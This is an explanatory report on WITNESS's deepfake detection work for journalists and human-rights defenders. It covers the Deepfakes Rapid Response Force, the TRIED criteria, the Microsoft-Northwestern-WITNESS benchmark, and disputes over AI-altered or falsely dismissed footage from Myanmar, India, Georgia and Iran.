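# Mahsa Alimardani and WITNESS on deepfake detection for human-rights defenders

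## WITNESS, Mahsa Alimardani and the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force from 2018

Mahsa Alimardani is a digital-rights researcher and the associate director of the Technology Threats and Opportunities programme at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend human rights. Her programme deals with synthetic media, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. Deepfakes are synthetic media that imitate a real person. Journalists and human-rights defenders have to expose fakes and also defend real footage when someone calls it fake. WITNESS helps with both through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force (the Force), which has sent suspect files to forensic experts since March 2023.

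The work began in 2018 with a meeting of specialists from several fields on how to prepare for deepfakes. WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* makes twelve recommendations. The first is to calm the rhetoric, and it argues that deepfakes extend older problems of deception and that alarm is itself harmful. A later one calls for global equity in access to detection systems. To test these ideas outside the United States and Europe, WITNESS met journalists, activists and researchers in São Paulo in July 2019 and held a workshop at the University of Pretoria that November. WITNESS's *DEEPFAKES* documents the São Paulo meeting.

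Alimardani came to deepfake detection from the study of censorship. She has been a doctoral student at Oxford since October 2017, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Mahsa Alimardani*, and works on information controls and political communication in authoritarian settings, particularly Iran. At ARTICLE 19, another human-rights organisation, she led research and advocacy on internet censorship, surveillance and digital repression in the Middle East and North Africa, according to WITNESS's *Mahsa Alimardani, Associate Director*.

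Public records place her move to WITNESS between 2023 and 2025 but don't give an exact date. In 2023, re:publica's conference page *Mahsa Alimardani* still listed her as a senior researcher at ARTICLE 19, and in 2025 Advertising Week listed her under her present title. The WITNESS staff archive dates her profile to 12 March without a year, which would fit 2024 or 2025. Either way, her colleagues had already launched the Force.

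Sam Gregory, who joined WITNESS in 2000, argued publicly early on for something like the Force. He became executive director in April 2023 and stepped down on 28 August 2026, as WITNESS (2026) announced. shirin anlen, who writes her name in lower case, is the organisation's AI research technologist and impact manager. She was running the Force in early 2024, when she spoke to the Global Investigative Journalism Network for its *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. Zuzanna Wojciak, a programme associate, supports the detection work and has written up many of its cases with anlen. Alimardani leads the wider work on how new technologies affect human rights and has recently researched AI in the Iran war.

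### Detection, provenance and the liar's dividend

A detection tool is software that examines a finished file for signs that AI made or changed it. Its main advantage is that it does not require cooperation from whoever made the file. But it depends on those signs surviving, and some disappear each time a platform compresses a clip or someone films it off another screen.

With provenance, a camera or editing program records where a file came from and what happened to it, and keeps that information with the file. WITNESS's *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* describes tools that could show who made a piece of media, how and where they made it, and how others later edited it. C2PA is the leading open standard for signed provenance data, which users see under the name Content Credentials. WITNESS co-chairs the C2PA task force on threats and harms. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal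 that the maker of an AI system places in its output so that software can recognise it later.

Provenance data is of little use for a clip that has passed through five messaging groups before a journalist sees it, unless someone recorded that data at the start and every service along the way preserved it. *TRIED*, a 2026 conference paper by anlen and Wojciak, therefore treats detection as indispensable even as provenance standards advance.

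Both methods are relevant to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains when people can dismiss real evidence as fake. A wrongdoer can gain this advantage without using any technology, as long as the audience knows deepfakes exist. In a May 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, WITNESS (2026) reported that about one-third of the cases the Force had analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated.

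### A forced confession in Myanmar

In March 2021 Myanmar's military-run broadcaster MRTV showed Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of Yangon, saying that he had given the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi silk, dollars and gold bars. Viewers noticed that his lips and voice were out of sync, and many concluded that the army had faked the video. Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* reported the next day that some had run the clip through online detectors, including deepware.ai and sensity.ai. One check classified it as fake with more than 90 per cent confidence.

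Gregory thought it more likely that the minister was delivering a forced confession and that compression had caused the visual flaws. If he was right, the detector had produced a false positive, marking authentic footage as AI-made. In that case, the public had good reason to distrust the video, but because the confession was forced, not because the footage was fake. He told Coconuts that people who assume everything is fake make it easier for the army to dismiss citizens' videos of its abuses. Two years later, he could cite instances of the army doing so.

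He gave a fuller answer in a July 2021 blog post for WITNESS (2021). He argued that the amateur investigators had a tool but did not know how it worked or when it failed, and had nobody to ask. He concluded that open tools without support were more dangerous than useful. He called for more training in media forensics for journalists and rights defenders around the world, and for a standing group of forensic experts who could assess claims of high public interest, including claims that a real recording was fake.

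The post also drew on focus groups of journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa, which WITNESS had held earlier that year with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The groups discussed who should have access to detectors, since forgers can study a detector that is open to everyone and learn to evade it, but limiting access to platforms and researchers leaves the people facing the fakes without one. Many participants leaned towards controlled access through a trusted intermediary. They also wanted open tools for the poorest and most vulnerable users, and warned against assuming that a country's dominant media houses were trusted at home or free of ties to government.

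### How a file passes through the Force

The Force, launched less than two years later, follows the controlled half of that design, with WITNESS as the intermediary. Its users are journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights defenders. GIJN reported in early 2024 that under-resourced newsrooms could apply through an online form to have a "high-impact" clip analyzed. anlen explained there that the Force mostly works with fact-checkers and local journalists who have limited access to detection tools, and is less likely to take a request from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, which have their own investigative resources.

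The Force chooses cases by their stakes and difficulty. It gives priority to content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights, according to WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*. The sign-up form, WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, describes the workload as some of the most difficult deepfake cases and claims. These criteria leave much to the staff's judgement. During the pilot year, the experts looked at dozens of clips, and the Force chose six to investigate in depth. Four of the six were audio, which surprised anlen's colleagues.

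WITNESS then passes the file to specialists. In early 2024 it could call on 15 teams, about 40 people, from research institutions and companies. Some specialise in video, images or audio, and others know a particular region. The teams reach their own conclusions. Some have declined files because the quality was too low for a reliable result.

Each team usually starts with its own detectors and then weighs their output against what a person can hear, see or find out about the file. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a 2025 brief on its criteria for judging detection tools, reports that in 33 per cent of cases the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. In one of these cases, the detectors gave contradictory results for a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier allegedly giving a Nazi salute, so the analysts went back to manual verification and further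 image tools.

The journalist receives a written explanation in which WITNESS staff put the experts' findings in plain language and describe how the analysis worked and where the models are weak. The newsroom then decides what to publish. During India's general election, the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts published an example of this wording, about an audio clip of a supposed conversation between the politician Swati Maliwal and a YouTuber. WITNESS, using detectors from the company DeepMedia, reported large spikes in the detection score at several points, which it took as significant evidence of AI manipulation.

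The 2025 brief also breaks down two years of cases by medium and region. Audio made up 64 per cent of cases, video 31 per cent and images 5 per cent. Partners in Africa sent 30 per cent, those in Asia and Europe 28 per cent each, and those in Latin America 14 per cent. Advanced tools failed to give reliable results in 36 per cent of cases. The brief does not give the total number of cases behind these percentages. On its page, the Force promises "timely" analysis but sets no deadline, so an outsider cannot tell how quickly it responds.

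### Four cases

The best-documented case began in April 2023 in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. K. Annamalai, state head of the Bharatiya Janata Party, released a 26-second recording in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then the state's finance minister, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it fabricated. Annamalai then released a much clearer 56-second clip in which the same voice disparaged Thiagarajan's party and praised its rival. Local institutions declined to help the journalist who investigated the clips, according to One Young World's profile of him, *Nilesh Christopher*. The Force arranged three independent tests, and Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) printed the results with each team's reasoning.

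DeepMedia's analysts listened to the clips and then ran their detector. They found the first clip too noisy to judge. They considered the second authentic, with 87 per cent confidence from the detector, and added that no current text-to-speech system could easily produce that southern Indian accent at that fidelity.

A team of six led by Luisa Verdoliva at the University of Naples Federico II instead collected 50 minutes of clean speech from three of Thiagarajan's public talks and measured how much the voice in each clip differed from it. The second clip stayed under their threshold throughout. The first began under it and then drifted away, though the researchers cautioned that noise could explain the drift.

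Reality Defender, a detection company, was the only team to call the first clip "very likely fake". It cited several words that dropped out as if a voice converter had failed on them. It judged the second clip likely authentic because of its filler words, broken sentences and shifts of emotion.

The three teams agreed on one clip and split on the other. DeepMedia's 87 per cent is no more impressive than the score that misled viewers in Myanmar. The finding on the second clip deserves more trust because two other teams reached it by different means, and all three gave reasons that a reader can examine. The reasons based on what voice generators could not do in 2023 will weaken as the generators improve, while comparisons with known speech will stay useful for longer.

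A detection tool wrongly flagged as AI a video submitted as evidence in a Georgian legal proceeding against protesters. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, explain that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and to a red circle drawn around a key area. The Force's experts recognised both as ordinary editing, added to point out what mattered to the case. The tool had correctly detected that the picture was altered, but it could not determine why. A court that saw only the flag might have thrown out usable evidence or wrongly suspected a forgery.

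In Bolivia the disputed file was audio in which the businessman Marcelo Claure allegedly discussed his influence over the country's media. One team of experts generated an AI version of Claure's voice as a control sample and compared it with the submitted recording. Wojciak and anlen call the method incredibly insightful but do not report the verdict it led to. The method requires advanced skills and authentic samples of the speaker's voice, and a village official or local activist may have few recordings online. A cloned voice also has characteristics specific to the generator that made it, and a forger may have used a different generator.

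In the Ghanaian case, by contrast, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic, but anlen and Wojciak report that the experts found it hard to supply evidence for that conclusion.

### Why authenticity is harder to prove

Their difficulty arises because authenticity is harder to prove than manipulation. An analyst can show that a file is manipulated by finding one good trace, such as a distortion typical of voice-conversion software, but showing that it is authentic requires ruling out every method of faking it, including methods that no detector was trained on. A clean result may mean that nobody tampered with the recording, but it may also mean that compression removed the traces or that the forger used a newer model.

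Even a perfect AI detector would miss a human impersonator, because the recording would contain no trace of AI. When fact-checkers in Georgia sent the Force a leaked call in which a senior cleric, Dorote Yurashvili, apparently withdrew his support for protests, they asked both whether AI had made the audio and whether the speaker was really him. Wojciak and anlen therefore recommend comparing voices where samples exist. They also describe a disputed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, in which a native Spanish-speaking linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm it was genuine.

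All this work is slow and takes skill, and it falls on the person defending the recording, while a politician can call it a deepfake in one sentence.

### The limits of a selective service

The Force depends on specialists from universities and companies who choose to take part and can decline a file. Two of the three teams in the Indian case came from firms that develop detection tools, so they had a commercial interest in showing that detection works. This is a reason to value the split verdict and the university's separate test. Language is a more frequent obstacle. Experts told WITNESS several times that they did not know the local language or context well enough, so they had to rely on the tool's output alone and could not spot its errors. Some analysts also relied on the tools alone when they chose not to watch extremely graphic footage sent by a human-rights group, though in that case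 several tools agreed.

The way cases are selected also limits the Force's statistics. The Force receives cases that a journalist already doubts, and WITNESS then keeps the consequential and difficult ones. A third of these cases turned out to be real footage that someone had called fake, but that share can't be used to estimate how often this happens across social media.

Capacity remains the Force's tightest constraint. When WITNESS invited new members ahead of 2024, it said expansion would depend on its own and its partners' resources. On 24 September 2026, WITNESS announced the first regional version in its *News and Events*, a Force for Brazil that connects local fact-checkers with forensic experts ahead of the October elections. A national team should ease the problem of language, but it may not keep up with the volume of fakes. Earlier that year, the fact-checking organisation Aos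 Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented Brazilian voters, which had already drawn millions of views.

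## Unequal access to detection tools: the 2025 criteria and the 2026 benchmark

The Force took on only a few dozen cases in its first two years, so most journalists with a suspicious clip have to rely on whatever detection tools they can get. Those tools work best on clean, high-quality files, which journalists rarely receive. WITNESS uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detection tools can do in tests and what they do for the people who most need them. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes tools designed for English, fast connections and laboratory conditions that fail in noisy, multilingual places with few resources. WITNESS finds the gap widest in the Global Majority, its term for the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

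Detection tools are highly accurate when a clip shows someone talking straight to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise, according to anlen and Wojciak. One deepfake that the Force analysed, of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, met these conditions, but few disputed clips do. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. Open-source and commercial models both did poorly on these deepfakes. The researchers concluded that the academic datasets on which many detectors score well are out of date and unlike the fakes people encounter. The open-source models improved significantly after further training on material similar to the 2024 deepfakes, so developers could close part of the gap with better training data.

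### Why tools fail on the files journalists have

Low quality and heavy compression can erase the traces a detector looks for, and they come first in WITNESS's list of the limits that the Force's experts raised most often. A video from the Philippines purportedly showed the president snorting cocaine, but its quality was too poor for detection tools to be of any use. Forgers can exploit the same weakness. anlen and Wojciak describe a public detector that labeled an AI-generated image as fake, then labeled it as authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

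Other recordings are of a kind missing from the tool's training data. In a leaked walkie-talkie transmission from Sudan, military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. Radio speech often falls in a different frequency range from the speech in training data, and the Force's models produced inconclusive results. The analysts reported low confidence, which anlen considers better than giving a bad answer.

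Some tools could not analyse a leaked clip from Cambodia, which allegedly captured a former prime minister ordering an assassination, because they did not support Khmer. Noise and compression interfered with others. Experts told Wojciak and anlen that the tools were less accurate on recordings in Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish because the training data did not include these varieties. Developers are moving towards audio models that work equally well in any language.

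The Force's experts warned that, in a video of a former Ghanaian president, his darker skin and the heavy compression could together lead detection tools to a wrong result. They also noted that the datasets behind popular detectors consist largely of white faces, and that tools trained on them more often label other people as fake. One team's detector did produce a false positive, which its human experts caught. This case alone cannot show how much skin colour and compression each contributed to the error. To find out, a developer would have to run the same tool on clips of equal quality showing people with different skin tones. Many detectors also analyse only faces, so they cannot help with footage of an explosion.

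The Naples team used comparison with authentic recordings for the Indian finance minister. This method failed in a Venezuelan case about a local journalist because there was too little public material to compare.

Practical barriers can stop a journalist before the analysis begins. One fact-checker considered a voice-recognition tool exclusionary because it required programming in Python. Other tools need a stable internet connection or a powerful computer. Many charge per check or by subscription, and researchers told anlen and Wojciak that some free or cheap services raise their prices once enough people depend on them. Paying does not guarantee a reliable result. Someone with sensitive footage may hesitate to upload it to a company that does not explain how long it keeps files.

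### The 36 per cent figure

The Force's experts have better tools than most newsrooms, but these gave no reliable result in 36 per cent of its cases from March 2023 to April 2025. WITNESS attributes this to factors such as heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. The only count of cases is in WITNESS's press release for the criteria, *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, which refers to "over 40 real-world cases". If these are the cases behind the percentage, the tools gave no reliable result in about 15 of them, and one case more or less would change the percentage by more than two points.

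The press release also words the finding more strongly, stating that 36 per cent of cases failed to yield reliable results. The original claim is about tools, and experts could still solve a case by other means when their tools failed or disagreed, as they did with the photograph of the Ukrainian soldier.

Because the Force favours difficult cases, the figure probably overstates how often good tools fail on ordinary clips. But it may understate the problem for journalists working alone, whose tools would probably have done worse on the same files. The sample is more useful for showing which obstacles defeat good tools, and the same few obstacles appear in cases from several continents.

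A Mexican case allows a rare direct comparison of public and more advanced detection tools. A viral image appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo. Journalists ran the suspected fake and the suspected original through several public detectors. The results contradicted one another, and one detector marked the original photograph as manipulated. The Force's experts then used more advanced tools and concluded with high confidence that the viral image was manipulated. anlen and Wojciak attribute this result to the better tools. The experts' skill may have mattered as much, since they would have known which results to distrust.

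### How a confidence score misleads

Many detectors give their result as a confidence score, and fact-checkers often told anlen and Wojciak that these scores were hard to interpret. The chance that a clip with a score of 90 per cent is fake also depends on how often the tool flags real clips and on what share of the clips being checked are fake, so it may not be 90 per cent.

Suppose a newsroom checks 100 clips, 20 fake and 80 real (the numbers here are invented). On clean files, its tool catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the real clips. On degraded files, it catches 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the real clips.

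| Files (illustrative) | Fakes caught, of 20 | Real clips flagged, of 80 | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| Degraded | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |

Even on clean files, almost a third of the alarms are wrong. On degraded files, two in three alarms flag a real recording, which could be a citizen's video of an abuse. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many of the clips are fake. If 50 of the 100 clean clips were fake, 45 of the same tool's 50 alarms would be right, or 90 per cent. A newsroom therefore needs to know how often a tool errs on files like its own, which a single score does not show.

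### The six TRIED criteria

WITNESS responded with TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a set of criteria for judging detection tools. anlen and Wojciak wrote it, drawing on the Force's cases and on interviews with experts and fact-checkers. They thank Alimardani, among others, for commenting. anlen (2024) had published an earlier set of demands based on the Force's work. WITNESS scheduled the official launch of TRIED for July 2025, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

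The first criterion is performance in real-world conditions. Developers should train their tools on low-resolution, compressed and resaved files, and on audio with music, noise and overlapping voices. The checklist also covers telephone calls and walkie-talkies. Developers should test the tools before release on deceptive media that has actually circulated.

The second criterion, transparency and explainability, requires developers to replace labels such as "real" and "fake" with a description of the evidence and its strength. The tool should show the moment or part of the picture where it found manipulation and warn users when it is given a file outside the range it can analyse. anlen and Wojciak propose a standard factsheet for every tool, covering its intended use, its limits and its test results.

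To meet the accessibility criterion, a developer has to decide who the tool is for and make it usable for them. This means an affordable price, clear rules on stored data, no need for advanced technical skill and, where connections are poor, a version that works offline.

Fairness begins with lawfully collected training data that represents different populations and languages. Outside testers from several regions should look for blind spots. As anlen and Wojciak recognise, their demand for broader data carries a risk, because police can also use large collections of faces for surveillance. Developers therefore have to protect privacy while they broaden the data.

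For durability, developers should regularly retest a tool on cases with known answers, tell users when they last updated it, and withdraw it from public use if they stop maintaining it. Cases with noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria prompted some of the Force's teams to update their models to handle background noise.

The last criterion is that a tool should fit into wider verification work. When it cannot reach a conclusion, it should still give the user information to combine with other evidence, such as satellite images or witness testimony. This is hardest for a recording of a supposed private phone call, where a reverse search finds nothing and the detector may be the main source of evidence.

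Developers grade their own tools on a checklist worth up to 177 points. A "yes" earns three points, a "to do" with a justification earns two, and a justified "no" earns one. A tool counts as "truly effective" above 143 points and "moderately effective" from 107 to 142. These thresholds are generous enough that a developer who had done nothing on the list, but justified a "to do" for every item, would score 118 and qualify as moderately effective. The checklist also sets no minimum accuracy. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask a developer than as a grade.

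### Explaining a tool without helping forgers

An explanation of how a detector works can help forgers as well as journalists. Someone who knows what data the detector was trained on can design a fake to evade it. For this reason, anlen and Wojciak recommend that developers disclose a tool's purpose and the types of media it can handle, but not its source code or the particular patterns it detects. They also warn regulators that strict disclosure rules could weaken the tools.

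This compromise settles only part of the conflict. The checklist rewards a tool for showing exactly where it found manipulation. Journalists need that detail to check the result, but a forger who can upload drafts to the same tool can use it to learn what to fix. The developer must therefore still decide who should have access, a question WITNESS's focus groups discussed in 2021.

### The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark

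Researchers need a benchmark, a common set of test files, to measure how many fakes a detector catches. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026) presented one in the March 2026 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Alimardani is one of the paper's 14 authors, along with her colleagues anlen, Wojciak and Gregory. In July 2025, the three organisations had released a first version of the benchmark, which *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

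The first version contains more than 50,000 files: 40,000 audio clips, 10,750 images and 270 videos. The researchers wanted a few samples from each of many generators, whereas older datasets often held thousands of samples from only a few. Each generator leaves its own traces, so a detector that recognises the output of one may miss that of another.

Microsoft's researchers collected 250 images from each of 43 image generators, including recent versions of Midjourney and Google's Imagen. Some of the images are inpainted, meaning AI replaced only part of the picture, which generally makes them harder to detect. The researchers also added images altered to fool detectors. For video, they collected ten clips from each of 27 generators, 13 that create whole scenes and 14 that make a person appear to say something. They removed the sound because they tested audio separately.

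Northwestern University researchers made the audio with 40 voice generators dating from 2017 to 2025. They had each one speak 250 sentences, which produced 10,000 clips. If a generator had no official voice, they used the voice of one of 206 dead people, since university ethics rules for research on human subjects do not cover the dead. They then made three altered copies of each clip, one with electronic noise, one with background sounds and one with the speech stretched in time.

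WITNESS contributed real cases from the Force, with labels based on the experts' analysis. A case is labelled "likely-manipulated" if the experts found evidence of AI, "likely-authentic" if they found none, and "inconsistent" if they could not reach a conclusion because of poor quality or a gap in language or context. The Ghanaian politician's video is labelled likely authentic, and the deepfake of the Ukrainian adviser likely manipulated. Because the labels are expert judgements, a detector whose result differs from one is not necessarily wrong.

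The real cases matter because the files made for the benchmark leave out much of what the Force encounters. The audio clips use sentences from an English speech collection, so they cannot be used to test how a detector handles Khmer or Libyan Arabic. Half the clips last less than 2.7 seconds, far shorter than a leaked phone call. Because all the files made for the benchmark are fake, a developer can use them to count the fakes that a detector misses, but needs authentic recordings to count false positives, which discredit real evidence. The July 2025 description does not give the number of real cases.

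It doesn't report detector scores either, so it provides a test but doesn't rank tools. The partners have kept adding to the collection, and Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026. Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS's *MNW Benchmark Dataset* lists 15,250 images.

The terms forbid training a detector on the files. A detector that had learned from them could score well on the test and still miss new fakes. The researchers kept the number of samples from each generator low partly to make such training less attractive. They admit they cannot prevent it, so they advise buyers not to evaluate commercial detection tools with the benchmark. That advice rules out comparing two paid tools before choosing one, which is the use a newsroom would most want.

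### Measuring the gap and closing it

The criteria and the benchmark can widen access only indirectly, by prompting developers to build better tools or persuading someone to pay for them. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) found in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that leading detectors failed on their new collection of deepfakes without retraining. A developer whose tool fails the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS test also learns about a weakness, but has to find other files to correct it, and for Khmer or walkie-talkie audio, somebody first has to collect those files.

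Services do more to give journalists access to detection. Northwestern has offered journalists a detection system as a public good since July 2024. Roca and colleagues list Agence France-Presse, the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times* among its users. Every news outlet they list is European or North American, though they say there are many other users. The Force's new Brazilian branch is closer to the people WITNESS wants to reach.

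WITNESS also asks governments and leading companies to subsidise access for journalists and human-rights groups, and to fund training and maintenance. With such support, the Mexican journalists could have got a reliable answer without the Force. It would not have helped with the Philippine video, which required better detection methods or a better copy of the file.

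## Disputed footage from Iran, June 2025 to April 2026

Between June 2025 and April 2026, Iran went through two wars and a violent crackdown on protesters, and people disputed footage from all three. Alimardani wrote about these disputes with several colleagues, and her account of who benefits from doubt about the footage changed as new cases emerged.

### The gate of Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, in which an explosion blows the prison gate apart. *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or mentioned the clip and later removed it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

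In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) judged the clip likely to be AI-made. Forensic analysis had matched it to still images of the gate in a 2021 article, and the Force reached the same conclusion. DW made a similar match but dated the photograph to 2023. Both dates are well before the strike, so the discrepancy does not weaken the finding. In both the photograph and the clip, the same tiles were missing and the same shrubs were bare, but pictures of the real damage in June show trees and bushes in leaf.

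Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the clip too compressed to analyze easily. He thought it more likely that someone had used an AI tool to turn the old photograph into a video. The case therefore depends much more on the source photograph, which anyone can compare with the clip, than on a detector's score.

It is less certain who made the clip. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) links it to a covert network of X accounts that aimed to bring down the Iranian government. One account posted it at about 12:05, during the strikes, according to the AI Incident Database. Dawn reported that Citizen Lab thought it highly unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge of Israel's plans could have worked so fast. The timing suggests such knowledge but doesn't prove it, because the strikes had begun at 11:17 and a generator can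 animate a photograph in minutes.

The strike was real, which helped the clip pass as genuine, but the clip misrepresented it as a precise hit on a gate. The actual strike killed prisoners, visiting relatives and people who lived nearby.

### Borhan Street and the Force's own reliability

The Force and outside analysts disagreed about another clip from the same war. Iranian state media circulated footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the Tajrish district of Tehran, showing a bombed six-storey building, scattered cars and burst water pipes. Nobody seriously disputed that the strike had happened or that it had killed civilians. Some of the Force's advanced tools found evidence of generative AI in the video, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. Farid and the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found no conclusive signs of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory called the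 case unresolved.

The clip was a recording of a CCTV screen, which is about the worst material for a detection tool. Security cameras often record at low resolution and compress video heavily, and filming the monitor adds glare, flicker and the second camera's noise. These flaws can hide the traces an AI generator leaves in a fake, or give a real clip odd textures that a tool mistakes for such traces. Any metadata describes only the second recording.

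The scene also had no usable faces, so tools that check whether lips match the sound, or look for the seam where a new face meets the neck, could not help. But anyone could compare the street with other pictures of it, and journalists did.

BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) confirmed a surveillance video of a strike in Tajrish on 15 June by matching it with images taken just after the attack and during repairs some days later. Sinaiee's *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (2025) reported that the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh also judged the video genuine. It appears to be the Borhan Street clip, since the date, district, burst water main and type of camera all match. State television aired it on 3 July, so 15 June, which Alimardani and Gregory give as the date it circulated, is probably the date of the strike.

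If it is the same clip, some of the Force's tools produced a false positive and its experts agreed with them. Human experts had corrected the software in the Ghanaian and Georgian cases. Here they were examining the same degraded picture that the tools had analysed, and an analyst who already has a positive score can easily find something in such a picture that looks wrong. The Force's 36 per cent figure would not include a case like this, in which a tool gave a wrong answer. WITNESS deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, but a newsroom also needs to know how many of the Force's findings later evidence has overturned.

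Viewers still had reason to be suspicious, because Iranian state television had broadcast AI-generated images of Israeli F-35 jets supposedly shot down over Iran. As with the forced confession in Myanmar, a broadcaster's record of deception led people to doubt a recording that was probably real.

### Protest footage during the January shutdown

Protests spread through Iran in late December 2025. On 8 January 2026 the government cut the country's internet for nearly three weeks while security forces killed thousands of people. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how the government's defenders, in Iran and abroad, called videos of the crackdown fake, old or AI-generated. They demanded impossible proof of every killing and accepted official denials without scrutiny, although forensic analysis, geolocated videos and hospital records had confirmed mass casualties.

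Alimardani explained the tactic on the American radio programme On the Media, in *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, using a picture from 28 December. Someone in a tall building had filmed a protester sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. A blurry still from the video spread widely, and people compared it to the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square in 1989. Somebody then sharpened the still with a generative AI editing tool, which merged two of the officers into one, and the Israeli government's Persian-language account shared the altered version. She said the story then became that the whole scene was an Israeli conspiracy. This was dangerous for detained protesters because the authorities were forcing them to confess that they worked for Israel.

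The original video still existed, so there was no real doubt that the protest had happened. In her second, less certain example, an account claiming to belong to the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group, accused others on 30 December of dubbing chants in favour of the former monarchy over protest footage. Alimardani looked for the dubbed version and found that the accusing account had been the first to post it. She concluded that a government operation posing as exiles had made both the fake and the accusation. Pro-government accounts quickly spread the claim, and the government is known to run such false personas. These facts fit her explanation but do not prove who ran the account.

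Some of the January footage was fake. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that NewsGuard, an American company that monitors disinformation, had found seven AI-generated protest videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them.

The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* makes the same argument that Alimardani drew from such cases. It starts from the point that the protests and killings were real, yet accusations of AI manipulation surrounded the evidence for both. This is the liar's dividend applied to a whole body of footage, where one exposed fake makes people doubt unrelated recordings. The essay mentions similar confusion in Turkey in 2025, where AI-generated images of real protest moments circulated, but calls Iran perhaps the most fraught case. Some Iranian crowds called for the crown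 prince's return, while others chanted only against the government. A rumour about dubbed chants could therefore change what protesters seemed to want, even to outsiders who accepted that the protest had happened.

The shutdown made such rumours harder to answer. Contacts in Shiraz sent photographs of blood on the pavement that showed only the ground, because raising a phone higher could have exposed the photographer. The photographs therefore left out the shop signs and buildings that an investigator would use to work out where they were taken.

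### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a new war, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern port of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic. Afsaneh Rigot founded the De|Center, which works on human rights in technology design.

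Not everyone who rejected the pictures blamed AI. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) records one X user's claim that a photograph of the burial site was taken in Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. A photograph can be miscaptioned without AI, and people disputed war photographs on these grounds long before image generators existed.

AI did add to the confusion. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that a widely shared picture of people leaning over body bags at the funeral was fake. The Atlantic's *The Fog of AI* describes an image from the day before the strike that showed military equipment inside a school in Isfahan. The image was AI-generated and had a visible Google Gemini watermark. The essay argues that it prepared audiences to see the Minab school as a military target. The timing is consistent with that argument, but it doesn't show how many people who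 excused the strike had seen the image.

An authentic photograph of graves also does not prove how many people died or who fired. A *New York Times* investigation found that a precision strike had hit the school during attacks on an adjacent naval base, and a preliminary American military inquiry concluded that US forces were most likely responsible.

### Invented heatmaps from Niloofar Square

*How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) documents the next two cases, in which people who wanted to discredit real photographs presented what looked like laboratory results.

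While working for a state-affiliated news agency, Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran on 1 March. *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* later published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that all the pictures were very likely AI-generated.

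In image forensics, a heatmap colours each part of a picture according to how irregular the software finds it. If someone has replaced a face, the strongest colour should appear there. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the media verification group MeVer, said the colours on Kouchari's photographs did not pick out anything meaningful. He added that detectors of fully AI-generated images usually assess the whole picture, while localised maps are more typical of tests for older kinds of retouching. The heatmaps' colour scale had the nonsensical labels "Low / High / Map", and İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

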